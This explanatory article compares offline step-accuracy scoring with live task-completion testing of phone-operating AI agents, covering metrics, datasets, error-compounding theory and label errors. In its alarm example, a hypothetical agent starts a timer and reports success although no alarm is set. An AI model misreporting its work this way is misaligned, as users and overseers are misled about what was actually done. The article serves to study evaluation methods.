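# Offline next-action prediction and live task completion as measures of phone-operating AI agents

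## Two ways to score an agent that operates a phone

A phone-operating agent is a language model, usually one that reads images, that carries out instructions by tapping, typing and scrolling on a phone. A user might ask it to set an alarm, put rice in a shopping cart or text a friend. Researchers measure how well an agent does such tasks in two ways. In offline evaluation, they show the agent each screen saved while a person carried out the task and compare the action it proposes with the one the person took, without running anything on a phone. In live evaluation, which papers usually call online evaluation, the agent controls a real phone or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer), and a check at the end determines whether the task was completed.

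Offline evaluation has long been more common than live evaluation. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, found that more work scores single predicted actions than whole tasks. Recent papers often report both scores, as Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) do in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*. An agent's offline score can overstate or understate how well it completes live tasks.

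### What the agent receives and returns

At each step the agent receives the instruction, a view of the current screen and, in most designs, a history of earlier steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the state of a device, which includes every running process, from the observation, which is the part the agent sees. A screenshot is an observation that shows the app in the foreground but not what is running in the background. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions over a whole task.

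Some agents work from a text list of the elements on the screen, either instead of the screenshot or alongside it. Android keeps such a list, the accessibility tree, for software that helps people with disabilities. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, built an agent that reads only this list. Each entry gives an element's text, position and status, such as whether a switch is on. Phone screens in their data held about 200 elements on average, so they kept only elements that had text or were of an important type. The agent's prompt also records each past action and its outcome in a short line, such as a click on "Search" followed by the word "successful".

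The agent answers with one action in a fixed format. Li and colleagues' agent could click, long-press, type, scroll in one of four directions, go back, go to the home screen, open a named app, wait, or end the task as either successful or infeasible. It had to give coordinates for a click and the text for typing. Locating the right element on the screen, usually as a pair of tap coordinates, is called grounding. An agent can plan well but ground badly, for example if it correctly decides to press "Submit" but gives a point beside the button.

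A model's harness consists of its prompts, memory, action format and step limit. Both kinds of evaluation test the model and the harness together.

### One task, scored both ways

Suppose a person has recorded the task "Set an alarm for 6:30 am" in five steps: open the Clock app, tap the add button at the bottom of the alarm page, type 06:30, tap "Save", and stop. An agent given the same instruction opens the Clock app, then mistakenly taps the "Timer" tab at the top of the screen.

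In offline evaluation, the scoring program marks the second step wrong and moves on. For the third step, it shows the agent the screen the person saw next, which has an empty time field. The history lists a successful tap on the add button, although the agent never proposed one. The mistake does not affect the remaining steps, and the agent types 06:30, taps "Save" and stops, matching the recording each time.

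In live evaluation, the tap on "Timer" opens the timer page, so the agent sees that page at the third step, with its own mistaken tap in the history. It may then tap the "Alarm" tab, find the add button, and finish the task in seven actions, where the person needed five. Or it may type the digits into the timer, press start, and report success, leaving a timer running and no alarm set.

The difference comes down to what goes into the agent at step *i*. Let *r* stand for recorded screens, *a* for recorded actions, *s* for the screens that the agent's own actions produce, and *b* for those actions:

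- Offline: bᵢ = agent(instruction, rᵢ, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)
- Live: bᵢ = agent(instruction, sᵢ, b₁ … bᵢ₋₁)

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, identify two assumptions behind offline scoring. The first is that the agent stays on the recorded path, since the screens are static and cannot respond to any other action. The second concerns the history, which somebody else produced and which may lack the reasoning the model would have written down. Li and colleagues add that a recorded history contains almost only actions that worked, but on a real device an action can fail because the screen had not finished loading or the target could not be found.

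### What each metric counts

Five measures recur in this literature, though their names vary between papers. On the alarm task, the same agent gets quite different scores depending on the measure.

| Metric | What it counts | The alarm task |
|---|---|---|
| Type match | Steps where the kind of action (tap, type, scroll) equals the recorded kind | 5 of 5, because the mistaken action was also a tap |
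| Grounding accuracy | Tap steps where the location is right | 1 of 2 |
| Step accuracy | Steps where the kind of action and all its details are right | 4 of 5 |
| Offline task success | Recorded tasks where every step matched | 0 of 1 |
| Completion rate | Tasks finished in live evaluation | 1 of 1 if the agent finds its way back, 0 of 1 if it starts a timer |

An agent asked to set an alarm can have a step accuracy of 80% and still achieve nothing, because it starts a timer instead. It can also score zero on offline task success even if it recovers from a mistake in the live run and sets the right alarm.

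Step accuracy is also called "step success rate" or "exact match". Step accuracy and offline task success go back to the partial and complete matching scores in *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), which took them from earlier work. The partial score is the number of correct actions in a recorded task divided by the task's length, and a complete match is a partial score of 1. *Android in the Wild* averages partial scores over tasks. Other papers, such as *Imagine to Act* (2026), pool all steps, which gives long tasks more weight.

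Metrics with the same name can use different rules for deciding whether two taps match. Rawles and colleagues accepted a tap within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded tap, or one in the same detected element after enlarging that element's box to 240% of its size. Li and colleagues required the tap to fall inside the recorded element's box, reasoning that Android responds to a touch anywhere within an element. Yu and colleagues allow a distance of 14% of the screen's width for grounding accuracy but require a tap inside the box for step success rate, so a tap can count as accurate even when its step counts as failed.

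Most scoring programs also accept a few equivalent actions. Li and colleagues treat the command to open an app as equal to tapping an element labeled with the app's name, and the "go back" command as equal to tapping the on-screen "Back" button. They compare typed text with the recorded text and match scrolls by direction.

Papers do not even test on the same set of steps. According to *UI-AGILE* (2025), some use 7,708 steps from Li and colleagues' AndroidControl dataset, while others draw 500 at random. Qu and colleagues leave out steps that open an app and any step where the model's answer has no counterpart in the dataset's list of actions. Step accuracies on AndroidControl are therefore comparable only if the papers followed the same procedure.

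Completion rate has variants too, but its basic form is the number of tasks completed out of the total. *PACT* (2026), for example, reports 80 of 116 tasks completed, or 69%, on AndroidWorld, the best-known live test. *Imagine to Act* reports both the share of tasks completed in one attempt and the share completed in at least one of three attempts, which can't be lower.

The type of instruction matters as much as the matching rule. A high-level instruction states the goal of the task ("Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am"). A low-level instruction describes the next action ("set the hours to 6"). Papers that use AndroidControl usually report a "High" condition, in which the agent gets only the goal, and a "Low" condition, in which it gets both the goal and the description of the next action. In the Low condition, most of the planning is already done, and the agent is left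 to find the right element.

Scores are much higher with low-level instructions than with high-level ones. The best model that Li and colleagues trained reached a step accuracy of 86.6% with low-level instructions and 71.5% with high-level ones, on test tasks similar to its training data. *OS-ATLAS* (2024), which introduced a family of open models for operating screens, reports almost the same gap for its larger model after training on AndroidControl, with scores of 85.2% and 71.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without such training, scored 28.4% and 21.2%. An agent in live use normally gets only the goal, so its completion rate is best compared with scores from the High condition.

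### Three recorded datasets and a live test

Android in the Wild, released by Google researchers in 2023, made offline scoring possible on a large scale. It contains 715,142 demonstrations of 30,378 instructions. People operated an emulated phone on a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, and were advised to imagine that a friend had asked them to do the task. The dataset's size is somewhat misleading because about 87% of the demonstrations (625,542) involve Google's own apps and cover just 306 instructions.

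AndroidControl followed in 2024, with fewer recordings but much more variety. Over a year, 20 paid annotators recorded 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 apps. They chose the apps themselves and controlled a physical Pixel phone through a web page. Before each action, they typed a short description of it, and these descriptions became the low-level instructions. They also marked each recording as successful, failed or infeasible.

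GUI-Odyssey extended the method to tasks that run across several apps, such as finding a recipe, saving it in a notes app and ordering the ingredients. For *GUI Odyssey*, Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024) wrote instruction templates, varied the items and apps in them, and recorded demonstrations on emulated phones and tablets. They checked that each sequence of actions completed its instruction. The first version had 7,735 recordings. The published version, described in *GUIOdyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2025), has 8,334, which average 15.3 steps, nearly three times the AndroidControl average.

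*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), also first released in 2024, is a live test with 116 tasks in 20 apps. Each task has a program that prepares the phone, one that checks the result and one that cleans up afterwards. Most checks inspect the device's state, meaning its files, databases and settings, to see whether the agent reached the goal. For a task that asks the agent to send a text message, the program looks in the messaging database for a message with the right number and wording. For a drawing, it looks for a file with the right name in the right folder. When the relevant data are hard to access, as with a timer that the agent should set but not start, the program examines the elements on the screen. The result does not depend on the steps the agent took.

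Each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks is a template whose names, dates and amounts change from run to run, so the tasks can produce a practically unlimited number of goals. The agent usually gets twice as many steps as the human annotators needed, which would be enough to recover from the wrong tap in the alarm example. At release, the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people, but current agents do far better.

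| | Android in the Wild | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey (2025 version) | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Offline | Offline | Offline | Live |
| Size | 715,142 demonstrations | 15,283 demonstrations | 8,334 demonstrations | 116 task templates |
| Coverage | 159 apps, at least 198 websites | 833 apps | 212 apps | 20 apps |
| Average recorded steps | 6.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 | Not applicable |

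### Why offline scoring is common

An ordinary app gives no signal that a task has succeeded, and a person judging an agent by watching it has to pay constant attention and still makes errors. Android in the Wild (Rawles et al.) therefore proposed a method that was "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy".

Offline evaluation is faster largely because it can run steps in parallel. The screens and history for every step are recorded in advance, so a model can process all the steps of all the tasks at the same time. Qu and colleagues built a toolkit that uses this approach to run more than 30 models on five recorded datasets. In live evaluation, each step has to wait for the previous one to finish and for the phone to respond. The multimodal agent tested at AndroidWorld's release took an average of 3.9 minutes per task, so one pass through the 116 tasks on a single emulator would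 have taken about seven and a half hours.

Emulators are also harder to set up than a recorded dataset, which is a collection of files. Chen and colleagues found that AndroidWorld's virtual phones needed direct access to physical hardware and would not run in the software containers used on computing clusters. They had to rewrite the checking programs and the connection between agent and emulator before they could train an agent on AndroidWorld.

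Those files also stay the same, whereas an app on a live phone may show different products tomorrow or have a new layout next month. To keep conditions constant, AndroidWorld fixes the version of Android and of every app, and sets the clock back to the same minute of 15 October 2023 before each task. It also uses only apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. This excludes most shopping, banking, travel and social media apps, where a live agent would need an account and might spend real money. AndroidControl includes a task to put 5 kg of basmati rice in an Amazon cart. Anyone can test an agent on the recorded screens without an Amazon account or any risk of buying something.

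For these reasons, recorded datasets cover many more apps than live benchmarks do, 833 in AndroidControl against 20 in AndroidWorld. AndroidControl also has more tasks, but the totals of 15,283 and 116 exaggerate the difference. Li and colleagues assign 13,604 of their demonstrations to training and 137 to tuning, which leaves about 1,540 for testing. Each of these is a single fixed case, whereas an AndroidWorld task is a template that can generate many cases. AndroidControl still covers far more apps in testing, with 296 in just the part of its test set that resembles the training data.

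Many developers also train their models on recorded demonstrations. Each recorded step consists of an instruction, a screen, a history and the action a person took. Training a model to produce that action and testing it on unseen steps require the same kind of data in the same format. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward strengthens the better ones, can use the offline metrics directly. Qu and colleagues give a model one point for the right type of action and another for the right details, so its reward at each step is the sum of type match and exact match. A team that trains this way gets an offline score with almost no extra work, but it has to set up a live test to measure the completion rate.

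## What step accuracy implies about finishing a task, in theory

If an agent matches the recording at each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it matches all *t* steps of a task with probability *p*ᵗ. At a step accuracy of 84%, that probability is about 42% for a 5-step task and 7% for a 15-step task, which are roughly the average task lengths in AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, respectively.

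This rule predicts offline task success. It predicts the completion rate only under stronger assumptions, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lists: step accuracy stays constant, each step is independent of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, so one error ruins the task. Applying the rule to a phone agent's completion rate also requires assuming that every action that differs from the recorded one is wrong.

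Sinha and colleagues also use the rule in reverse, to find the number of steps *H* at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* at 50%, an agent with 84% step accuracy can finish tasks of about 4 steps. At 92% it can manage about 8, at 96% about 17, and at 98% about 34. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the task length an agent can finish, so going from 96% to 98% gives about the same proportional gain as going from 84% to 92%.

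### Alternatives, recoveries and interruptions

Some mismatches do no harm. An agent that taps a search icon where the person scrolled down a list may reach the same product. An agent can also undo some real errors, for example by pressing "back" after it opens the wrong menu. But problems on a live phone, for example a page that fails to load, can disrupt a task even if the agent does nothing wrong.

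The table below adds these effects one at a time for an agent with 84% step accuracy. The fractions are made up for illustration.

| Assumption added | Steps that do no lasting harm | Success over 5 steps | Success over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mismatch ruins the task | 84.0% | 42% | 7% |
| A third of mismatches are valid alternatives | 89.3% | 57% | 18% |
| The agent can undo half of its true errors | 94.7% | 76% | 44% |
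| Each step carries a 3% risk of a fatal interruption | 91.8% | 65% | 28% |

An agent with the same step accuracy could complete either 7% or 44% of 15-step tasks. Interruptions would have to ruin about 11% of steps to cancel out the other two corrections. The calculation still overestimates completion in one respect, because undoing an error takes extra steps. Each extra step can also go wrong, and live tests usually have a step limit.

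### Errors that cluster in certain tasks

Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks, which use familiar apps, and matches only 68% of steps in the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 84%. If each task has 15 steps, the agent finishes all the familiar tasks and almost none of the others, so it completes about 50% overall, while the multiplication rule predicts 7%. When tasks are of equal length, this kind of variation always makes the completion rate higher than the rule predicts.

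For longer software tasks, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version of the multiplication rule, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, the agent's success rate halves with every fixed increase in task length, and the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time.

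Ord later dropped this hypothesis because the risk appeared to fall as a task went on. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant. For example, the success rate of the agent with familiar and unfamiliar apps drops from 100% to 57% over the first 5 steps but only from 57% to 50% over the next 10, although its error rate never changes within a task.

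Running the same task repeatedly helps separate these explanations. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of data from METR, a group that tests AI models. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. This suggests that much of the failure comes from particular tasks an agent can't do. It is less clear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in one release of the METR data point to a rising risk, but in another release the direction depends on how METR obtained the human times.

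### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that involved no screens. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it didn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

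All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no mistakes. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With a fully correct history they did much better, but still worse than on the first turn, so the length of the history also reduced accuracy. Larger models were no less sensitive to errors in their history, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by them.

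Offline evaluation always supplies a correct history, so step accuracy will overstate how well phone agents perform in live use if they behave like the models in this experiment. The effect may be small for agents that reason before they act. The experiment can't show how large the effect would be on a phone, where a mistake also changes the screen.

### Compounding error

How a changed screen affects an agent's later actions is a classic problem in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. A mistake may lead it to situations the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another.

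Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the agent errs in a situation the expert visited, and let each of a task's *T* steps cost between 0 and 1. The agent's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most:

T² · ε

One *T* comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make its first mistake, so the probability that it leaves the expert's path is at most T·ε. The other comes from the steps that remain after that mistake, since the agent may go wrong on all of them and there are at most *T*. With ε at 1%, the limit is 0.25 for a task of 5 steps and nine times as high, 2.25, for a task of 15.

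Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows how the damage can grow this way. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. When it is given the correct previous item, it is wrong 1% of the time. When it relies on its own previous answer, the expected number of mistakes can reach about 0.15 over 5 items and 1.1 over 15. If the errors were independent, the expected numbers would be 0.05 and 0.15. The first condition resembles offline evaluation, and the second resembles live evaluation.

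The limit grows with the square of the task length when every step is scored, but a completion rate scores each task only once. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general limit, proportional to R·H·ε, where *H* is the number of steps and *R* is the largest total reward for a task. If each step can earn one point, *R* equals *H* and the limit grows with the square of the length. If the only reward is one point for finishing, *R* is 1 and the limit grows in proportion to the length.

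An agent that never departs from a successful recording finishes the task, provided the phone responds as it did for the person who made the recording. For a task of H steps and an average error rate of ε per step, the probability of departing at some point is at most H·ε. An agent with a step accuracy of 84% should therefore complete at least 20% of 5-step tasks, even if its errors are not independent and every departure makes the task fail. For 15-step tasks, the bound gives no minimum above zero, since 15 times 16% is more than 100%.

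How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the agent can recover. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single mistake adds at most *u* to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the agent's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·ε. Here ε is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which offline evaluation does not measure. On a phone, *u* is small for opening the wrong tab and large for sending a message to the wrong person.

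Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent acts, an expert labels the right action for each situation it reaches, and the agent trains on the enlarged dataset. This teaches it what to do after a mistake, which recordings of successful runs rarely show.

Errors don't always compound, even without this remedy. Foster and colleagues show that an agent trained with logarithmic loss, the usual way to train language models, doesn't necessarily fall further behind the expert as tasks get longer. This requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that a single model handles every step and can represent the expert's behavior. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, agents trained on a fixed number of demonstrations did not fall further behind as the task grew longer. The T² limit describes the worst case, so it can't by itself predict a phone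 agent's completion rate.

### The GUI-Libra theorem

None of these limits gives an agent credit for valid alternative actions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, which introduces a family of models for operating phones and websites, prove a theorem that does:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

- *J* is the probability that the agent completes the task in live evaluation.
- *H* is the maximum number of steps.
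- *M* is the offline score, the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action in a recorded state. A state consists of the instruction, the current screen and the history.
- *η* (eta) is the average probability, in the same recorded states, that the agent takes a valid alternative action.
- *C* measures the mismatch between the states the agent visits and the recorded ones. For each step and each recorded state, divide the probability that the agent is in that state at that step by the state's share of the recorded data. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

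The expression in brackets is the probability that the agent takes an invalid action in a recorded state. An agent that takes the recorded action 84% of the time and a valid alternative 10% of the time takes an invalid action the other 6% of the time.

The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action.
2. The probability of failure is then no greater than the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the *H* steps.
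3. The agent may visit difficult states more often than they occur in the recordings, but at most *C* times as often. The probability of an invalid action at any one step is therefore at most C · (1 − M − η).
4. Adding this up over *H* steps gives a probability of failure of at most H · C · (1 − M − η). Subtracting it from 1 gives the theorem.

Yang and colleagues use an invented example to show why *η* matters. In it, a task is one decision with three possible actions: the recorded one, a valid alternative and an invalid one.

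| | Recorded action | Valid alternative | Invalid action | Offline score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Agent 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Agent 2 has twice the offline score but completes far fewer tasks. If it were a later version of the same model, training would have made it match the annotator's actions more often but left it less able to do the task. Yang and colleagues warn that training toward the recorded action can have this effect and can also leave an agent with fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

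They therefore recommend a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version during reinforcement learning, which limits changes in both *C* and *η*. In their training runs, the correlation between offline and live scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

### What the theorem can guarantee

The theorem relies on conditions that phone tests rarely meet. It assumes that only invalid actions cause failure, which rules out app crashes and agents that run out of steps on a valid but slow route. It also assumes that the recorded action is always valid, yet Yang and colleagues themselves found errors in the action type or coordinates of about 20% of AndroidControl steps.

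The most restrictive condition is that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings. Because the history is part of the state, even a valid alternative action leads to an unrecorded state unless someone else recorded the same choice. Most AndroidControl tasks have only one recording, and for these the condition holds only if the agent follows that recording exactly until the last step. Alternative actions can therefore count as correct under the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover most of what happens after an agent takes one.

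Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weak because *C* is usually large. In a set of 5-step tasks where every step has its own screen, the states at step 3 make up a fifth of the recorded data, but a live agent at step 3 is certain to be in one of them. At least one of those states must be five times as likely at step 3 as in the data overall, so *C* is at least 5. By the same reasoning, *C* is at least about *H* for any task length, even if the agent follows the recordings perfectly.

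With *H* and *C* both at 5 and 6% invalid actions, the theorem gives:

1 − 5 · 5 · 0.06 = −0.5

A completion rate can't be negative, so a negative lower bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee that the agent completes half of its tasks, the rate of invalid actions would have to be 2% or less for 5-step tasks and about 0.2% for 15-step tasks. The multiplication rule instead predicts a completion rate of 73% for 5 steps, if invalid actions occur independently and any one of them fails the task.

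The simpler limit of H·ε gives a stronger guarantee here: with the same offline score of 84%, the completion rate is at least 20%, even without counting any valid alternatives. The theorem counts them but gives a weaker guarantee because it compares each step with the recordings as a whole. Comparing each step only with recorded steps at the same position, such as step 3 with recorded third steps, would remove the extra factor of 5 for an agent that stays on the recorded paths.

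The theorem is more useful for identifying what an offline score leaves out. Two agents with the same *M* can have different completion rates because one takes more valid alternatives or reaches more unfamiliar screens. A recorded dataset provides neither *η* nor *C*. Estimating *η* requires somebody to judge the unrecorded actions, and estimating *C* requires live runs, which would also measure the completion rate directly.

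### Whether offline task success is a lower bound

Sager and colleagues go further in their survey, calling offline task success a lower bound on the true success rate, because a dataset records one route for each task and other routes may also work. They cite a web agent by Zheng and colleagues whose success rate was 12% offline and 36% in live evaluation.

This argument shows that an agent can succeed live on tasks it fails offline. For a lower bound, it must also succeed live on every task it passes offline, or at least make up for the ones it loses. Let *S* be offline task success, *r* the share of those tasks that the agent also completes live, and *q* the share of the remaining tasks that it completes live. Then:

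Completion rate = S · r + (1 − S) · q

If *r* is 1, the completion rate can't be lower than *S*. But suppose an agent passes 30% of 15-step tasks offline, and each live step carries a 3% risk of a fatal interruption. The agent then completes 63% of the tasks it passed offline, which contributes 19 percentage points to its live completion rate. To reach 30%, it also has to complete about 16% of the tasks it failed offline.

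Interruptions are one reason *r* can fall below 1. Sager and colleagues mention notifications that cover part of the screen when discussing real-world conditions, but they don't apply the point to the lower bound. They also note that updates change apps. An agent may match a recording from 2023 perfectly and then fail because the button it needs has moved to another menu.

A subtler reason is that the live history can differ from the recorded one even when the agent matches every step and so takes essentially the same actions as the person. The recording may describe those actions in an annotator's words, while the live history contains the agent's own descriptions and reasoning. An error in these notes can mislead the agent at a later step. In offline evaluation, the program replaces the notes with correct ones before the error has any effect.

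A loose matching rule can also break the bound. On a crowded screen, a tap close enough to count as a match in *Android in the Wild* may land on a different button, which in live use would open the wrong page.

It is therefore reasonable to treat offline task success as a lower bound on live completion rate if the tasks are the same, the phone is unchanged, matching is strict, the recordings are correct, and the history is like the one the agent would produce itself. The bound does not apply to a different set of tasks. For example, an agent's offline task success on AndroidControl is not a lower bound on its completion rate on AndroidWorld, which has different apps and instructions.

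Sager and colleagues call step accuracy a conservative estimate of how many steps are correct, because it penalizes valid alternatives, but they warn that higher step accuracy does not necessarily mean more completed tasks. The estimate is conservative only for recorded screens. An agent can choose well on all of those and still choose badly on the screens it reaches after a mistake.

### Biases in each direction

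Offline evaluation can make an agent look worse or better than it would be in live use:

| Feature of offline evaluation | Agent looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded action counts as correct | Worse | Valid alternatives count as errors |
| The agent can't return to an earlier screen | Worse | It gets no credit for noticing and undoing a mistake |
| The history lacks the agent's own reasoning | Worse | It may lose track of a plan it would have written down |
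| The next recorded screen appears after any action | Better | A mistake never leads to an unfamiliar screen |
| The history contains only correct actions | Better | Earlier errors can't mislead the agent |
| Taps may match from a distance | Better | A tap can count as correct even if it misses the button |
| Recorded screens have already loaded | Better | The agent never acts too early or has to retry |
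| Apps and screens never change | Better | Updates and notifications can't disrupt the task |
| Some recorded actions are wrong | Either | The agent loses credit for a correct action or gains it for copying a wrong one |

The balance between these biases varies by agent. An agent that often takes a different route from the annotators and checks its work will tend to do better live than expected from its offline score, while one that has learned the annotators' habits but seldom notices its mistakes will tend to do worse. Since both can have the same step accuracy, no single correction can convert step accuracy into a completion rate.

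## Wrong labels and uncredited correct actions in recorded tests

In AndroidControl, some recorded actions are wrong, and many steps have other actions that would work just as well. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by correcting the wrong actions, accepting several actions per step, or replacing single recordings with a graph of an app's screens.

### Errors in AndroidControl

Yang and colleagues found that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's steps have the wrong action type or coordinates. At that rate, an agent that always acted correctly would have a step accuracy of about 80%, yet Li and colleagues' best model reached 86.6% with low-level instructions. Either the errors are rarer in the steps Li and colleagues tested, or the model had learned to reproduce some of them from its training data, which come from the same dataset.

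Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, began to suspect the dataset when training on more of it sometimes made their models less accurate. They describe three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of samples | Example task | Recorded action | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 37.6% | Find literature art in the Artsy app, with search results already on the screen | Swipe left | Tap one of the results |
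| Unclear instruction | 24.1% | Get inspiration from a particular artist's work on DeviantArt | Tap the search section | Rewrite the instruction to name the section where the work appears |
| Several valid actions | 8.1% | Look for a venison goulash recipe in a cooking app | Type the text | Also accept a tap on the search bar |

These shares add up to about 70%, but Leung and colleagues also write that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. The figures would be compatible if the shares referred only to the steps they reviewed and those steps made up about 30% of the test. In that case, about 21% of all steps would have a problem, and about 11% would have a wrong recorded action. That is lower than Yang and colleagues' estimate, but the review covered only steps that several agents had failed, so it would have missed other errors.

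### What the corrections added

Leung and colleagues corrected the test in two stages. In the first, they replaced a scoring rule based on distance from the recorded tap with one that accepts any point inside the smallest screen element containing that tap. Li and colleagues already used element boxes when they released AndroidControl, so this stage mostly restores the dataset's original rule, although Leung and colleagues present the distance rule as the usual one.

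The second stage changed the instructions and answers:

1. Three models, Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1, attempted every item. Only items that all three failed went on to the next step.
2. A language model read each of these items along with the failed attempts. It chose a likely cause and proposed a new instruction or a new answer.
3. Human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals.

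All five models that Leung and colleagues tested at each stage improved on the harder half of the benchmark:

| Model | Original test | New tap rule | New tap rule and corrected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |

The paper defines these figures as the share of tasks with every step correct, but they look like step accuracies. On the original test, for example, InfiGUI-R1 located only 57.0% of its targets correctly, so it is unlikely to have completed 59.0% of tasks without a mistake.

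Qwen3-VL-235B gained 10.5 points in the first stage and 4.8 in the second. The new tap rule can't explain most of the first gain. The model's grounding accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, while its type match, which doesn't depend on where taps land, rose by 15.6. Something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the prompt or the way the scoring program parsed the model's answers. The other four models changed as the new rule would predict: grounding accuracy rose by 12 to 19 points and type match by about 2 points or less.

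The gains from the second stage are probably too high as well. The review covered only items that Qwen3-VL-235B had failed, so a correction could raise its score but not lower it. If any of the three models had matched a wrong recorded action, the item stayed unchanged and the model kept its credit. Some rewritten instructions also make the task easier. For example, the new DeviantArt instruction tells the agent to look in the "Daily Deviations" section, which it previously had to work out for itself.

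Leung and colleagues' model, Magma-R1, gained the most from the second stage, 6.2 points. They trained it on 2,400 samples from the corrected dataset, so it may have had an advantage on the corrected test.

### Two routes to the same setting

Correcting wrong labels doesn't help an agent that takes a different valid route. Suppose a person recorded the task "Turn on dark theme" in four steps: open Settings, tap "Display", tap the dark theme switch, and stop. An agent opens Settings but then taps the search icon, planning to type "dark theme" and tap the result, which leads to the same switch.

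Single-path scoring marks the tap on the search icon wrong. The program then shows the agent the Display page, with a history that lists a tap on "Display". The agent taps the switch and stops. Its step accuracy is 75% and its offline task success is zero, although its own plan would probably have worked.

Live evaluation avoids this problem because it checks the result. The 2024 test LlamaTouch ran agents in live apps and checked whether they reached certain states, whichever route they took. But somebody has to write such checks for each task. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) report in *Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents* that AndroidWorld's checks take up 17,458 lines of code, or about 150 per task. They developed MobiBench to give agents credit for alternative actions without running any apps.

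### Several accepted actions per step

MobiBench keeps one recorded route for each task but lists several valid actions at each step. In the dark theme example, it could accept both the tap on "Display" and the tap on the search icon. Whichever the agent chooses, it next sees the Display page, and its history records a tap on "Display". The agent fails the whole task if any of its actions is not on the list for that step.

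Im and colleagues took their recordings from three existing datasets, including LlamaTouch, and from snapshots of AndroidWorld. Two language models proposed valid actions for each step. Twenty-seven annotators then removed wrong proposals and added missing actions, and three independent annotators voted on the final list. The result covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, with an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

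Im and colleagues conclude from this average that a single-path test has up to a 66% chance of marking a valid action wrong. The chance would be that high only if agents chose among the valid actions at random, but agents and annotators probably both favor the obvious ones.

A better measure of the effect comes from their comparison of four ways to score the same agent on AndroidWorld's tasks. The agent was M3A, which Rawles and colleagues introduced with AndroidWorld, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Im and colleagues averaged the results over three runs and had three people judge the live ones:

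| Scoring method | All tasks | 5 to 11 steps | 12 or more steps | Crowded screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.3% | 31.5% | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| AndroidWorld's checks, live runs | 30.6% | 34.8% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| Several accepted actions, offline | 34.0% | 41.7% | 19.5% | 47.9% |
| One accepted action, offline | 16.2% | 20.8% | 0% | 29.2% |

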